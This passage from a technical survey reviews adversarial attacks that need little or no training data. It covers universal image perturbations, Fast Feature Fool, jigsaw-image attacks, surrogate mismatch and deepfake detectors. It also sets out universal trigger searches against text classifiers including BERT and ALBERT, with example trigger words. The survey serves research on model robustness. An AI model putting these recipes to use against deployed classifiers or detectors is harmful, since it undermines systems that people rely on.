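where Cᵢ is the network's score for class i and κ is a margin. Suppose the target class is "sea lion", κ is 10, and a photograph scores 4 for sea lion and 9 for its best other class. The loss is 5, and it falls as the sea lion score rises. Once sea lion leads by 10, the photograph stops contributing, and the optimiser works on the photographs that still resist. The loss never refers to what the photograph shows, so the attacker needs no labels, and the photographs need not contain anything from the network's 1,000 classes.

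The table gives results for perturbations made from ImageNet's training images and from three proxy datasets. COCO and VOC are object-detection datasets, and Places365 contains scenes. Each perturbation had an l-infinity norm of at most 10. The first number in each cell is the share of ImageNet evaluation images on which the perturbation fooled the network, and the second is the share that the network assigned to the target class. Both are averages over eight target classes.

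| Crafting images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9%, 48.6% | 77.7%, 59.9% | 92.5%, 75.0% | 91.6%, 71.6% | 80.8%, 66.3% |
| COCO | 89.9%, 47.2% | 76.8%, 59.8% | 92.2%, 75.1% | 91.6%, 68.8% | 79.9%, 65.7% |
| VOC | 88.9%, 46.9% | 76.7%, 58.9% | 92.2%, 74.7% | 90.5%, 68.8% | 79.1%, 65.2% |
| Places365 | 90.0%, 42.6% | 76.4%, 60.0% | 92.1%, 73.4% | 91.5%, 64.5% | 78.0%, 62.5% |

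On average over the five networks, switching to a proxy dataset lowers the fooling rate by at most 1 point. The rate of hitting the chosen class falls by 1 point with COCO and almost 4 with Places365. The Places365 drop is uncertain because results varied widely between target classes (the standard deviation for VGG-19 with Places365 was 17 points).

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) tested Zhang and colleagues' claim that untargeted perturbations need the original training set. It concluded from tests on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 that they don't, though the results depended on the loss function. With one loss, the average fooling rate was 94.2% using ImageNet images and 93.3% using COCO images as a proxy. With another, it fell from 88.3% to 77.5%, but the drop was only about a point when the attacker trained a network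 to generate the perturbation.

The original iterative DeepFool method works much less well with proxy data. Mopuri and Garg ran it on scenes from Places-205 to attack networks trained on ImageNet. It fooled CaffeNet on 73.1% of the ImageNet validation images but GoogLeNet on only 28.2%. With 10,000 ImageNet training images, the published rate for GoogLeNet is 78.9%, although a later rerun got 55%. Either way the drop is large, whereas Zhang and colleagues lost 1.3 points on GoogLeNet with a similar collection of scenes. This may be because iterative DeepFool takes the shortest route out of one image's current class, which depends heavily on that image, while a mini-batch method averages out such image-specific effects.

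### Fast Feature Fool

Fast Feature Fool, the method of Mopuri and Garg, uses no images to compute the perturbation. The attacker feeds the perturbation itself to the network, as if it were a picture, and changes it to make the network's convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. The loss is

−log ∏ āᵢ(v) = −Σ log āᵢ(v)

where āᵢ(v) is the average activation in layer i. The idea is that these spurious activations will still be there when the attacker adds v to a photograph, and will drown out the features that identify its subject.

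Using the product favors perturbations that raise the activations in every layer. If two layers have average activations of 1 and 9, their sum is 10 and their product is 9. Activations of 5 and 5 have the same sum but a product of 25. Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger perturbations than the sum.

The loss has no lowest value, so the optimiser soon pushes most pixels to the limit of ±10, where further updates have no effect. Mopuri and Garg therefore shrink the perturbation to the range ±5 every 300 steps. The computation took about two minutes for GoogLeNet, compared with nearly four hours for iterative DeepFool with 10,000 images.

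They compared the result with iterative DeepFool at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 training images, and the older method improved with every increase. The table compares their fooling rates with those for iterative DeepFool from the original paper and from the later DM-UAP experiments. All use an l-infinity budget of 10 and the ImageNet validation images.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool, no images | Iterative DeepFool, 500 images (rerun) | Iterative DeepFool, 10,000 images (rerun) | Iterative DeepFool, 10,000 images (original) |
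|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 16% | 55% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 27% | 75% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 26% | 75% | 77.8% |

Fast Feature Fool, which uses no images, has a higher fooling rate on all three networks than iterative DeepFool with 500 images. According to the 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, iterative DeepFool reaches a fooling rate of about 50% with 2,000 images, so Fast Feature Fool performs very roughly as well as iterative DeepFool with that many. This is partly because iterative DeepFool uses small samples badly. With 500 images, DM-UAP fools the same three networks on 88% to 97% of validation images, which is 32 to 53 percentage points more than Fast Feature Fool.

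Mopuri and Garg also argue that a perturbation made without data should transfer better to networks trained for other tasks. They tested perturbations computed on ImageNet networks against the same architectures trained on Places-205. Fast Feature Fool's fooling rate changed by 4 points on VGG-16 and 6 on GoogLeNet, while iterative DeepFool's fell by 19 and 25. But iterative DeepFool started much higher. If it started from its published rates, it still fooled the networks on about 59% and 54% of scenes, against 43% and 50% for Fast Feature Fool.

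### Artificial images

A data-free attacker can also invent images and run an ordinary attack on them. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used jigsaw images, which are mosaics of plain coloured blocks. They varied the size of the blocks because they reasoned that natural photographs are smooth over small areas and mix coarse and fine detail.

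Their attack, Cos-UAP, minimises the cosine similarity between the network's scores for x and for x + v, so it can use any picture. The comparison is unusually well controlled because only the crafting images change, while the method, the budget of 10/255 and the ImageNet validation images stay the same.

| Crafting images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
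| ImageNet training images | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Jigsaws with varied blocks | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% |
| Jigsaws with fixed blocks | 89.1% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 62.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5% | 48.7% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| Plain single-colour images | 80.0% | 39.9% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 29.9% |

Real images give a fooling rate 3 to 10 points higher than jigsaws on the first four networks and 25 points higher on ResNet-152. Very few real images are needed to get most of this gain. With 32 training images, which the attack rotated, cropped and flipped to add variety, the fooling rate was 93.5% on both VGG networks. With 64, it was 96.0% and 94.9%. An attacker with a few dozen photographs therefore has little reason to use jigsaws against these networks.

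Later methods try to make the invented images more informative. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) adds random noise to the current perturbation, treats the sum as an image, and draws new training samples from it, so the samples improve as the perturbation does. The rationale is that a universal perturbation, unlike pure noise or jigsaws, has content the network can recognize, since the network tends to give most perturbed images the same label.

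In *TRM-UAP*, Liu, Feng and colleagues keep the jigsaws and noise but replace Fast Feature Fool's objective with the ratio of positive to negative responses in a layer. Maximising this ratio also turns some slightly negative responses positive. They use only the earlier layers, whose features differ less between networks, and start with simple artificial images before moving to more complex ones.

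This work uses "data-free" loosely. Liu and colleagues check progress on a substitute dataset to decide when to stop, and Mopuri and Garg similarly use 1,000 held-out images. Neither check influences the gradient, but an attacker with no images at all could not run either one.

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses a universal perturbation to protect pictures from unwanted AI editing. The perturbation makes the editing model process each picture as if it had the content of a chosen target image. The method works with just noise or jigsaw images and the target image, but training on real pictures can make the effect stronger and more consistent.

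### Class impressions for text

Random words make poor substitutes for film reviews, so Singla and colleagues get their substitutes from the model. Their method, MINIMAL, first writes *class impressions*, which are sequences of words that the model assigns to a class with high confidence:

1. Start with "the the the" and choose a class, such as positive reviews.
2. For each position, use the gradient to find the vocabulary word that should raise the model's confidence in that class the most.
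3. Swap in the best words and repeat until the confidence stops rising.
4. Start again with different lengths and opening words, to get a few hundred impressions.

One positive impression includes the words "captivated", "enthrall", "artistry" and "passion". The attacker then runs Wallace and colleagues' trigger search on the impressions as if they were real reviews.

The version with data used the validation set, so this experiment directly compares held-out data with no data. The table gives the model's accuracy after the attack. The film-review triggers have three words. The SNLI triggers have one word, and the table uses the best of the three that Singla and colleagues list for each method.

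| Examples under attack | Accuracy before | Trigger from validation data | Trigger from class impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Negative film reviews | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI, one sentence follows from the other | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| SNLI, neither follows nor contradicts | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79% | 64% | 66% |

Using validation data gave an advantage of at most 2 points. The two searches often found the same words. "Nobody" was the best trigger in the third row for both, and for positive reviews the triggers were "worthless endurance useless" and "useless endurance useless". Singla and colleagues report removing sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless" is obviously one, so the film-review attack is easier than intended for both methods, which doesn't favour either.

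The likely explanation is that the model has stored the associations between words and labels that make triggers work. Singla and colleagues found that the words in a class's impressions tend to be unusually common in that class of the real dataset. A single word from one SNLI class's impressions could cut accuracy on another class from 91% to below 10%. An attacker can get such words from either held-out text or the model.

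MINIMAL was less effective against ALBERT, a larger pretrained model, on paraphrase detection. Accuracy fell from 95% to 45% on true paraphrases and from 80.9% to 61.6% on non-paraphrases. The paper's text reports that both fell by more than 70%, which doesn't match its own results. The paper gives no comparable results for an attack that uses data, so the weaker effect may be due to the model rather than the missing data.

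### One example and ten variations

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that class impressions speed up the search but aren't necessary. Their attack needs one example from outside the class the attacker wants the model to predict. They took this example from the test data, but an attacker could write one instead.

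The gradient from a single text is unreliable because it can change sharply if the text changes slightly. Li and colleagues therefore make ten variations of the text's embeddings in each round and combine their gradients. The *smooth* version adds a little random noise to the embeddings. The *integrated* version multiplies them by 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 1. The variations don't have to correspond to real words, since the attacker only needs their gradients.

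They tested 36 classifiers, one for each combination of three datasets, three architectures and four kinds of word embedding. They compared the attack with the method of Wallace and colleagues, which uses batches of real examples and had some success against 33 of the classifiers. The better of the attack's two single-example versions matched or beat that method on 20 of those 33, and was at least half as successful on 31.

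Both exceptions are convolutional models for Yelp, a dataset of customer reviews. The table shows attack success rates for all four convolutional Yelp models. GloVe and FastText are public sets of word embeddings, and BERT is a pretrained language model.

| Embeddings | Batches of real examples | One example, smooth | One example, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None pretrained | 100% | 0% | 0% |
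| GloVe | 91% | 0% | 37% |
| FastText | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| BERT | 24% | 14% | 2% |

Li and colleagues describe their attacks as failing on these models in general, but the integrated version almost always succeeded with FastText. The failures may occur because these networks keep only the strongest response of each filter across the whole text. If words in the one example already produce the strongest responses, the trigger words get little or no gradient. A batch of different reviews would help with this, but small variations of the same text don't.

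Choosing between the smooth and integrated versions is also a hidden use of data. On two convolutional film-review models, the smooth version scored 0% and the integrated version scored 100%. On a self-attention Yelp model, the smooth version scored 98% and the integrated version scored 0%. Reporting the better score assumes the attacker knows which version worked, which would be hard to find out with a single example.

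### Surrogates trained on images from another search engine

An attacker who has to train a surrogate on proxy data may end up with a model whose weaknesses differ from the target's. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied mismatches between surrogate and target in dataset source, model architecture and class balance.

They chose three two-class tasks (bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women) and collected one dataset per task from Google and another from Bing. After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures, they kept 10,000 images per dataset. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on every dataset at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, which produced 72 models. Each model served as surrogate and as target for seven attacks. Adding six simple image edits, such as blurring, brought the total to 12,960 tests.

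Architecture mattered most. Every attack did better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even when one was trained on Google images and the other on Bing images. When the architectures differed, the attacks almost failed, and simple edits like covering part of the picture with a black box often did better. A strict limit on pixel changes doesn't explain these failures, because the attacker could change pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than seven times the usual limit for universal perturbations.

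The study provides weaker evidence about the source of the data. Alecci and colleagues conclude that the source affects transfer, but they base this on comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. A difference between the two could just mean that the Google models were easier to fool, and those models were less accurate on men and women. The comparison doesn't measure how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker's data comes from the wrong source.

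Two other features of the design limit what an attacker with held-out data can learn from it. First, models from the same source were trained on the same images, so a "matched" surrogate shared the target's training data. Second, the paper describes removing duplicates within each dataset but not between them, so some images may have been in both the Google and Bing sets.

### Deepfake detectors

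In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the same scheme to five detectors of manipulated faces. They perturbed images from FaceForensics++, which the detectors had trained on, and from Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. The perturbation budget was 9/255 in the l-infinity norm. PGD is a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and FPBA is an attack that also targets frequency patterns.

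| Images under attack | Surrogate and target | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same detector | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Different detectors | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Same detector | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Different detectors | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Attack success fell by 23 to 40 points on the unfamiliar dataset when the attacker used the same detector as the target, and by 7 to 23 points with a different one. Every surrogate and target had trained on FaceForensics++, and only the images under attack came from elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. Where the detectors matched, a difference in training data can't explain the fall, because the surrogate and target were the same network.

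The dataset had a larger effect on defences. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on perturbed FaceForensics++ images from all three attacks and all five surrogates. Retraining cut the average success rate of perturbations made using a different detector from 68.7% to 6.2% on FaceForensics++ images, but on Celeb-DF-V2 images the rate rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.0%. Testing the defence only on held-out FaceForensics++ images would have missed this failure.

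### A checkerboard

An attacker can also do without data, parameters or a surrogate. In their jigsaw paper, Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to ImageNet images. They followed the protocol of Li, Guo and Chen's no-box attack, with the same eight target networks and l-infinity budget of 0.1.

The checkerboard reduced the networks' average accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 31.2% for the best surrogates trained on 20 images. Removing fine detail from each picture first, within the same perturbation budget, lowered it to 20.8%. Random noise left it at 67.3%, so the regular pattern causes the damage. Accuracy fell to 3.1% on VGG-19 but only to 50.5% on SENet, where the 20-image surrogates lowered it further, to 42.3%.

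A checkerboard is easy to see at a budget of 0.1. Still, the comparison suggests that success at this budget is weak evidence that the attacker's 20 images help.

### Held-out data, proxy data and no data compared

In each row of the table below, the last two columns use the same target, perturbation budget (or trigger length) and scoring set. Figures in different rows are not comparable. A higher fooling rate or a lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

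| Attacker's data | Access to the target | What the attacker has to collect | Measured success | Alternative on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source held-out data | Parameters | About 900 film reviews | Accuracy on positive reviews: 9.6% | No data: 9.6% |
| Same-source held-out data | None | 20 images for each surrogate | Average accuracy of eight networks: 31.2% | No data (checkerboard): 25.3% |
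| Proxy data | Parameters | Unlabelled photographs, such as COCO | VGG-16 fooling rate: 92.2% | ImageNet training images: 92.5% |
| No data | Parameters | Nothing (jigsaw images) | VGG-16 fooling rate: 89.5% | ImageNet training images: 97.4% |

Only the film-review row compares held-out data with no data using the same trigger search. In the second row, both the methods and the data differ. The two VGG-16 rows use training images for comparison, so they give only indirect evidence of what validation images would have achieved.
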